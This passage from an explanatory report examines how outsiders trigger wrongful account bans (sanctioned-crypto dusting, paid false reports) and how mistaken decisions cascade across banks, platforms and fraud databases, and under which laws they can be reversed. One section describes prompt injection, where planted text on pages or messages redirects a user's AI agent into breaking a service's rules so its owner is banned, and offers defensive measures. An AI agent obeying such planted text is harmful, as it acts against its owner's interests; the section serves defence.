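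One recipient, the investor David Hoffman, joined the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center and others in suing the Treasury in October. Coin Center's *Complaint* (2022) argued that anyone who wanted to harass Hoffman could keep sending him money, creating new reporting duties each time. This is one side's argument, but OFAC accepted in its answer that the duties applied.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case that OFAC had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash. OFAC (2025) removed the service from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision* quotes the Treasury as attributing the removal to its own review of "novel legal and policy issues". OFAC's removal notice kept sanctions on Roman Semenov, a co-founder, and listed eight cryptocurrency addresses as his. Anyone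 who controls one of those addresses can still send money to a stranger, so the removal did not end the risk of dusting.

### False reports for money and politics

Social platforms depend on users to report abuse, so anyone with an account can file a report that could trigger a ban. PetaPixel's *Scammers Accept Cash to Get Anyone Banned from Instagram* (2021), summarising an investigation by Motherboard, reports that sellers offered to get an Instagram account banned for as little as $5. Services that claimed to restore accounts could charge thousands of dollars, and the people selling bans appeared to be connected to at least one of these services.

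Meta described such a business in a February 2025 lawsuit against Idriss Qibaa of Las Vegas, who ran a service called Unlocked 4 Life. 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage* reports that Meta accuses Qibaa of getting accounts disabled simply by submitting false reports. According to Meta, Instagram disabled the accounts on the day it received the reports, and in some cases restored them the same day. Qibaa had boasted on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts and that he made over $600,000 a month.

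In a separate criminal case, Qibaa pleaded guilty to extortion, money laundering, stalking and threats, and received three years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada, *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*, 2025). Prosecutors did not mention Instagram in the sentencing announcement, so the conviction does not confirm how he got accounts disabled. In its own suit, Meta asked for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant fails to respond (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Qibaa*, 2025). Meta's version is therefore an allegation that Qibaa did not contest in that suit, though it is fairly credible because it makes Instagram's reporting system look bad.

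False reporting can also serve political ends. Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had tried to get activists and other government critics taken off Facebook (Meta, 2021). Its members used real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. Those numbers don't measure how many people lost their accounts.

Fifty reports are strong evidence that something is wrong if they come from unrelated people, but only one person's opinion if they all come from someone with fifty accounts. A platform should count related reporters as one and give more weight to people whose earlier reports turned out to be right. It can no longer assume that reports worded differently come from different people, because a language model can write fifty versions in seconds.

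Many reports are a good reason to review a post sooner, but the platform should base its decision on the post itself. Some complaints, such as impersonation claims, can't be settled from the post alone. For these, the platform has to ask both sides for proof of identity, and it can leave the reported account up in the meantime unless that account is asking people for money.

### Planted instructions for AI agents

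Outsiders can also cause a flag through someone's AI agent. An agent reads web pages and messages as it works, and it may treat text that a stranger has planted there as an instruction from its owner, which security researchers call prompt injection. The earlier example of an invoice with hidden instructions involved theft, but planted text could also lead an agent to break a service's rules and get its owner banned.

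Someone could plausibly get a chosen person banned by planting text that redirects the person's agent, but this is an inference from separate findings. Researchers have shown that planted text can redirect agents, and services have restricted people over what their software did. Meta suspended No Kings over a tool that read too fast, and Google cut off customers who had connected OpenClaw to its models. Neither case involved planted text.

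A careful company can see that wrong passwords and unwanted payments come from outside the account, but an agent's misconduct comes through a login or token that the owner authorised. The attack could also reach several services if the agent has access to many accounts. Limiting what the agent can do reduces the damage, but the owner also needs to show where the instruction came from. The agent's log should include the text it read just before the action, with the address of the page or the sender of the message.

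A shop's own records may show that an outsider triggered the violations. If agents belonging to 30 unrelated customers break the same rule minutes after opening the same product page, the page is a more likely cause than the customers. The shop should check the page for planted text, particularly in reviews on its own site. If an agent uses delegated access, the shop can cancel the agent's token and leave the customer's account open.

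An owner could also plant the text and pretend to be a victim. Cancelling the token is reasonable in either case, because it stops the agent before the shop has to decide who is lying.

### A test for each signal

Before letting a signal trigger enforcement, a company should ask who can cause the signal and how easily, whether the account holder did anything, and whether it could take a narrower or slower action. The table shows the answers to these questions for the three signals with documented cases.

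| | Wrong passwords | Money from a sanctioned address | Many abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cause it? | Anyone who knows the username | Anyone able to send from that address or service | Anyone with an account |
| At what cost? | Almost nothing | About $19 or $190 per victim in 2022 | As little as $5 for an advertised ban in 2021 |
| Did the account holder act? | Usually not, though some forget their password | Unclear from a receipt alone | Only the reported content can show this |
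| What could the company do instead? | Lock new password logins, but keep trusted devices signed in | Set aside the sum received and ask about it | Review the post before restricting the account |

A signal that is hard to fake today may become easy to fake once someone sells a tool for it, so a company should test a signal again when it suddenly produces many more flags or when more appeals against those flags succeed.

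Any delay also helps real offenders, by an amount that depends on how fast they do harm. Of the 2,000 flags from the beginning of this section, 950 concern offenders and 1,050 concern honest customers. If a wrongful suspension costs an honest customer $500 and a one-hour review would prevent 90% of the mistakes, the review saves honest customers about $472,500. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, waiting is worthwhile unless the average offender does more than about $500 of harm in that hour. Most spammers probably do less, but a thief in a bank account could do far more.

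When harm could happen quickly, the company can block the dangerous feature or content immediately and wait before doing anything wider. A bank can stop outgoing transfers while it checks who is using the account, but still let the customer's salary arrive. A platform should remove illegal images at once, whoever posted them, but find out who did before closing the account.

Offenders can also abuse rules that protect victims. If a company ignored every payment under $200 from a sanctioned source, a criminal could move $10,000 in just over 50 payments. The company could prevent this by ignoring no more than $200 a year in total. An attacker would then have to spend more than $200 on each victim instead of $19, and the company could review the few cases above the limit by hand.

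Repeated flags may mean that an offender is persistent or that someone is harassing the account holder. A company that increases the penalty with each flag will punish the most harassed customers most severely. If a review finds that an outsider caused a flag, the company should remove it from the customer's record so that it doesn't count towards the next decision.

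## Reversing a wrong decision everywhere it has spread

A company that discovers it was wrong about a customer can correct its own files and reopen the account, but the customer may still have no bank, phone line or shop if other companies acted on the same mistake. Reversing all of these decisions takes more than one successful appeal, and the customer usually has to organise the work.

### The order of work

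The owner of a wrongly closed account has six things to do, roughly in this order:

1. *Preserve the evidence.* Save the full text, time and case number of every notice, along with receipts and conversations with support staff. Download whatever the company still allows. Stay signed in on any device that still works, because an open session may be the only way to reach a file. Note which services failed and when.
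2. *Find the first decision.* Put the notices in order of date and ask each company whether it acted on its own evidence or on something another company supplied. The order in which the losses came to light may be misleading.
3. *Appeal that decision.* Explain what happened, attach the documents, and ask for a written statement that the decision was a mistake. A reopened account with no explanation is less useful, because other companies can't tell whether the owner was innocent or merely forgiven.
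4. *Correct every record made from it.* Ask the company whom it told, then send the written statement to each recipient and ask for confirmation that it has changed its file.
5. *Restore dependent services.* Start with the mailbox and phone line, since they open other accounts. Payment accounts come next, then whatever needs them.
6. *Confirm that new checks no longer repeat the mistake.* Make a small payment, ask for a fresh copy of any fraud record, and look again after a month, when companies may have repeated their routine checks.

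Deadlines are the main reason to depart from this order. An owner who waits for the result of one appeal may miss the time limit for another, so the owner should usually send every company a short appeal immediately and ask it to hold the case open. If a company allows only one appeal, the owner should instead wait for the written statement for as long as the deadline permits.

The company that made the mistake could do much of step 4 more easily than the customer, because it knows which companies it told.

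### Why the other restrictions stay in place

When a record is corrected or deleted at its source, copies held elsewhere often remain unchanged. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA copied entries from the public insolvency register about people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. The register deleted each entry after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copy for three years, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-26/22 and C-64/22, SCHUFA Holding*. A lender could therefore learn of the insolvency long after the register had deleted it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that private agencies may not keep such data for longer than the register does.

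A bank that refused a customer because of a fraud record will often say that it made an independent assessment, while the company that filed the record says that it only supplied information. Both statements may be accurate, but they leave the customer with nobody who accepts responsibility. A reviewer at the bank may also conclude, correctly, that the bank followed its procedure, even if the record was false.

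Time limits for appeals also differ. Google gives creators 21 days to appeal against suspension from the YouTube Partner Program, while EU law gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain. If the first appeal takes 60 days, the owner can still use the six-month procedure but has missed the 21-day deadline.

Finally, an appeal may require signing in to the account that the company has closed, as Buttfield-Addison found when Apple asked him to upload documents. A company can avoid this by accepting appeals through a separate web page and giving the owner a case number that works without signing in.

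### Jasmine Ault's appeal

Meta closed Jasmine Ault's Facebook and Instagram accounts on September 24, 2026. According to TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’*, she found the notice when she checked her phone in the middle of the night, then stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. SmarterArticles, drawing on a CBC report, writes that within minutes of pressing "appeal" she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again.

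Ault could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which did not resolve the problem, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026). She also had no way to tell her contacts that she hadn't blocked them. Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at York University, told the news agency that social media rules should cover being able to speak to a human at the company.

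Meta has not publicly explained the closure, so it may have been justified. Software alone probably rejected the appeal, given how quickly the rejection came. The appeal had little chance of uncovering any mistake, because Meta had told Ault only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", and she could not show that she had kept a rule without knowing which one it was.

Slower appeals can fail too. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, waited a week before Meta rejected her appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News that Meta had promised him an answer within one or two days, but he was still waiting after about 130 days (*Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*).

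A chatbot can reasonably explain a notice, collect documents and check that an appeal is complete. But if it can neither change the decision nor pass the case to someone who can, the user has no way to get a wrong decision reversed through it. In its June decision, the Oversight Board (2026) recommended that social media companies let users give written reasons for an appeal and prioritize human review in edge cases. Both changes would have helped Ault, but only if Meta had also named the rule.

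### What each law can reach

Several laws give customers more than Meta gave Ault. They differ mainly in which company they reach:

| Law | Who must act | What a customer can demand | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Reasons, a complaint procedure and outside review | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for others |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies that hold personal data, including those that calculate scores | Correction of data, and human review of some automated decisions | May 2018 |
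| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Banks and other regulated firms | Human involvement, an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision | July 2027 |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Agencies that report on consumers, and firms that supply or use the reports | Notice of a refusal based on a report, and an investigation of disputed entries | 1971, with later additions |
| UK rules on ending payment contracts | Banks and payment firms | 90 days' notice and an explanation | April 2026, for contracts made since then |

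None of them obliges every company in a cascade to reopen an account once the first company admits its mistake.

For a closed social media account, the most useful law is the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). A platform must tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, and whether it used automation. Article 20 lets users complain to the platform about removed posts, stopped payments and suspended accounts. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, so rejecting an appeal by software alone would break the law in the EU. Ault lives in Canada and could not rely on the Act.

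These rights apply when a platform acts because something the user supplied was illegal or broke its terms. They may not cover an automated security lock triggered by signs of a hijacking, such as the one on Noah's Google account. They also don't apply to banks.

### Taking a platform to an outside body

A user in the EU who disagrees with a platform can also go to a certified dispute body. The platform pays most of the cost. It has to engage with the process in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding.

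One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others. After it began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, they quickly became its most common type. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results up to March 2026:

- Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts.
- More than 5,000 of them fell within the centre's scope.
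- Platforms supplied the content that the centre needed in fewer than 150 cases.
- Of the suspensions it could examine, the centre found about 35% to be wrong.

The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find it, or sent only the short description on the user's profile. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. Even then, the user still has no account, and the centre has not established whether the suspension was wrong.

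It also excludes some of the people with the most to lose, because it does not accept cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. An EU user in Athenia Rodney's position, accused over material on an account that hackers had taken over, could not use it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes a Hungarian body that also rejected cases about accounts suspended after hacking, because it could not identify a platform decision that the law allowed users to challenge.

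The procedure works well when a body can examine the evidence and the platform cooperates. For example, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. The centre found that the post had not degraded anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, which TikTok did.

Platforms' cooperation with dispute bodies varies greatly. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body, on how often platforms ended up handling content as it had recommended. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok but about 13% for Meta's platforms. Counting only the cases in which complainants got what they wanted, it was 69% for TikTok and below 7% for Meta. Some of the article's authors work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the dispute system's growth, but they probably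 have little reason to exaggerate how often platforms ignore it.

### What reversal rates measure

Most disputes never reach an outside body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses reports from the largest platforms and puts the rate at 39% for the second half of 2025 (17.7 million reversals out of 45.3 million complaints). The two figures cover different periods and may count partial reversals differently, so they don't show that platforms became less accurate.

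These numbers are high enough that appealing is often worthwhile. But the people who appeal are not a random sample, so the 30% and 39% figures don't measure how often platforms get decisions wrong overall.

Suppose a platform restricts a million users, 50,000 (5%) of them by mistake. One in five of the wrongly restricted users appeals, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Of the 950,000 users it restricted correctly, 1% appeal, and 5% of those appeals succeed. The platform then receives 19,500 appeals and reverses 8,475 decisions, a reversal rate of 43%.

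If 5% of the correctly restricted users appealed instead, perhaps because the platform had added a more visible appeal button, there would be 57,500 appeals and 10,375 reversals. The reversal rate would fall to 18%, even though 5% of the platform's decisions would still be wrong. If the platform automatically rejected every appeal, the reversal rate would be zero.

Figures from outside bodies have the same weakness, and they also depend on how each body counts cases without evidence. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could review across all types of dispute, or 88% if default decisions are included. The overturn rate for account suspensions was only 35%, but the sample was small, and the platforms had partly selected it by choosing which content to supply.

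The public totals also combine deleted comments with closed accounts. To judge whether a platform can correct the decisions that start cascades, a regulator would need separate figures for account closures, including how long each reversal took and whether the user regained everything linked to the account.

### Reaching the company behind a score

Appealing to the company that closed an account may achieve little if that company relied on a score from another company. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. But if a bank makes the decision using a score that another company calculated, the customer must first establish which of the two the law covers.

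The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a German woman who was denied a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

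The court rejected that defence in four steps:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
3. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the woman significantly.
4. If only the bank's refusal counted, the customer would fall into a gap. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score whose details it did not have.

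A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The law forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, another law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

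This lets a customer challenge a mistake at its source instead of arguing with each bank. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that merchants almost always follow, though the court considered only creditworthiness. But EU countries may authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud, and a scoring company whose clients really investigate each case can argue that they do not draw strongly on its score. Only individuals have this right, so a limited company dropped by its payment processor can't use it.

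The ruling did not settle how much the score's maker must explain. The court addressed that in a case where an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

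An explanation of what would have changed the decision is especially useful to someone tracing a mistake. For example, "You would have passed if we had not recorded a closed account in March" identifies the record to correct. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

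### Making a correction travel

The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, usually within a month of asking. A company that corrects or deletes data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. This rule comes closest in EU law to what is needed to reverse a cascade, because one correction should reach every company that received the record. However, a bank that corrects its file does not automatically have to reconsider an account it has already closed.

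In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act provides a similar mechanism for credit reports and for the reports that ChexSystems and Early Warning Services provide to banks. A bank that refuses someone because of a report must say so and name the agency that supplied it. The person can get a free copy by asking within 60 days, and can dispute any entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time, and must delete what it cannot verify.

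After a deletion, the agency notifies past recipients of the report only if the person asks and names them. The person can name anyone who received it in the previous six months, or two years if an employer received it. A bank that receives a notice may still leave the account closed. A firm that supplied wrong information must send the correction to the other national agencies it told. The Act does not help someone whose Google or Meta account disappears because of the company's own records.

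So both systems are better at correcting wrong information than at undoing its effects. A customer should ask in each letter for both a corrected record and a new decision that doesn't rely on the error.

### New duties for banks

From July 10, 2027, banks in the EU must also meaningfully involve a person when they use automated systems to decide whether to accept or keep a customer. This requirement comes from *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), the part of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation that governs how firms may use personal data. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

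The word "meaningful" will matter more than whether a person is involved, because a reviewer who had only the information the software had could not have helped Atilio Andrade. The rule would help if it required reviewers to see the original evidence and gave them time to ask the customer about it.

Since April 28, 2026, UK regulations have normally required a bank or payment firm ending an open-ended contract to give 90 days' notice, instead of two months, and a specific explanation. The rule covers contracts made from that date, so many existing customers do not benefit yet. It also has exceptions, including for suspected serious crime, so it should help most when a bank drops a customer to save money and least when it wrongly suspects fraud. Even so, someone with 90 days' notice can correct a record and open another account while the old one can still receive their salary.

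### Records that a company can withdraw

These laws would work better if each record showed where it came from. RISC's "enabled" messages and removals from MATCH already pass on some corrections, but neither requires the receiver to reopen an account.

A stronger design, proposed here, would add four fields to every record that one company passes to another:

- its source, with a unique number
- the reason, in terms that distinguish a proven fraud from an unfinished identity check
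- an expiry date
- the number of any earlier record on which it relies

A company that receives a record would store the record's number with each decision based on it. If the source finds a mistake, it would send a signed withdrawal with the same number. Each receiver would have to confirm receipt, stop using the record, and make a new decision without it by a fixed deadline. It would also have to forward the withdrawal to anyone it gave the record to. If it kept the restriction, it would have to tell the customer what other evidence supports the restriction.

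The fourth field prevents two companies from confirming each other's mistake. Suppose a payment processor reports a woman for fraud, and her bank responds by blocking her account and filing its own report. A month after the processor clears her, its routine check finds the bank's report and flags her again. If the bank's report includes the number of the processor's original record, the processor can see that the bank had no separate evidence.

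If a receiver misses the withdrawal message, the expiry date ensures that the record still expires unless the source renews it. A shorter expiry period protects innocent people better but lets some fraudsters return sooner, so the source could renew a record after checking that its evidence still holds.

The design has drawbacks. Companies would have to keep a history of which record influenced which decision, and that history is sensitive. A criminal who gained control of a source could send false withdrawals, so receivers should pause and verify any unusual burst of withdrawals. Some companies might also refuse to withdraw a record for fear that the customer would sue, which is a reason to let an outside reviewer order a withdrawal.

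These rules would be easiest to introduce when companies set up a new exchange. The Oversight Board has also recommended that social media companies share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. Such an exchange could save lives, but a mistaken entry could seriously harm the account holder, so its members should agree on how to withdraw mistaken entries before they share anything.

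### One mistake at four firms

Ines, a hypothetical potter in Portugal, appears on television and receives 60 orders through her website within an hour. Her payment processor mistakes the surge for purchases with stolen cards, closes her account and files a record with a fraud database. Her bank finds the record two days later and blocks her account. On day 5, an online marketplace where she also sells finds the record and suspends her shop.

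Ines sends the processor a link to the programme and her delivery receipts, and the processor admits the mistake on day 20. The outcome then depends on whether the record can be withdrawn. The dates below are illustrative.

| Firm | Acts against her | Corrects this without withdrawal messages | Corrects this with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processor | Day 0 | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Fraud database | Day 0 | Day 50 | Day 21 |
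| Bank | Day 2 | Day 75 | Day 23 |
| Marketplace | Day 5 | Day 110 | Day 24 |

Without withdrawal messages, Ines learns about the database only on day 40, when the bank answers her request for her data. The database then takes ten days to check with the processor. The bank reviews her case only after she sends it proof of the correction. The marketplace's 30-day appeal period ended on day 35, so she has to apply as a new seller. The marketplace rejects her at first because it has kept its own copy of the record.

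With the messages, the processor withdraws the record when it reopens her account. The database notifies the bank and the marketplace the next day, and both make new decisions without the record. They reopen her accounts within three days.

The three services were unavailable for a combined 198 days in the slower version (20 + 73 + 105) and 60 in the faster one (20 + 21 + 19). The first 20 days are the same in both because a withdrawal message can't help until the processor recognises its mistake. A quick first appeal would help Ines more than the table shows, since the processor could have cleared her on day 1, before the bank had seen the record.

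### Whether fuller reasons help offenders

Companies often object that detailed reasons would teach criminals how to avoid detection. This is true of some details, such as how a company links accounts.

The CJEU has suggested that companies explain how different data would have changed the result. Such explanations are riskier for fraud blocks than for loan refusals, because a thief who learns that an older device would have avoided a flag can buy one. A borrower can't easily fake a higher income that passes the lender's checks.

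The weight of the objection depends on what offenders could do with the information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 closures are mistaken, and fuller reasons would help 20 more of those 50 customers recover their accounts. At the earlier figure of $9,500 for each wrongful closure, they would save $190,000. If each successful offender could use the reasons to do another $500 of harm, the added harm would equal those savings when 40% of the 950 offenders succeeded. At $10,000 of harm each, the figure would be 2%. Offenders can also share what they learn, which lowers both percentages.

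Companies can usually give a customer a reason without revealing how their detection system works. An honest customer needs to know what the company believes happened, such as a payment on May 3 or a particular post. An offender already knows what he did, but he may learn which of his actions the company noticed. The company can reduce that risk by describing the whole period it examined instead of the single payment that triggered the flag. Banks can do the same when they have filed a suspicious activity report, because the report is secret but the underlying transactions are not.

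If the company suspects that an account has been hijacked, it should give the details only after the owner has proved their identity, because the hijacker may be reading the messages. Where even the basic facts would expose a detection method, an independent reviewer could see the complete file and tell the customer only the result. The CJEU requires something similar for trade secrets, but a court is too slow for a customer who needs access to their salary within days.

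Sending withdrawal messages is much less risky than giving customers detailed reasons, because the messages go to other companies and need only identify an earlier record as wrong. Companies could therefore start sending them before agreeing on how much to tell customers.
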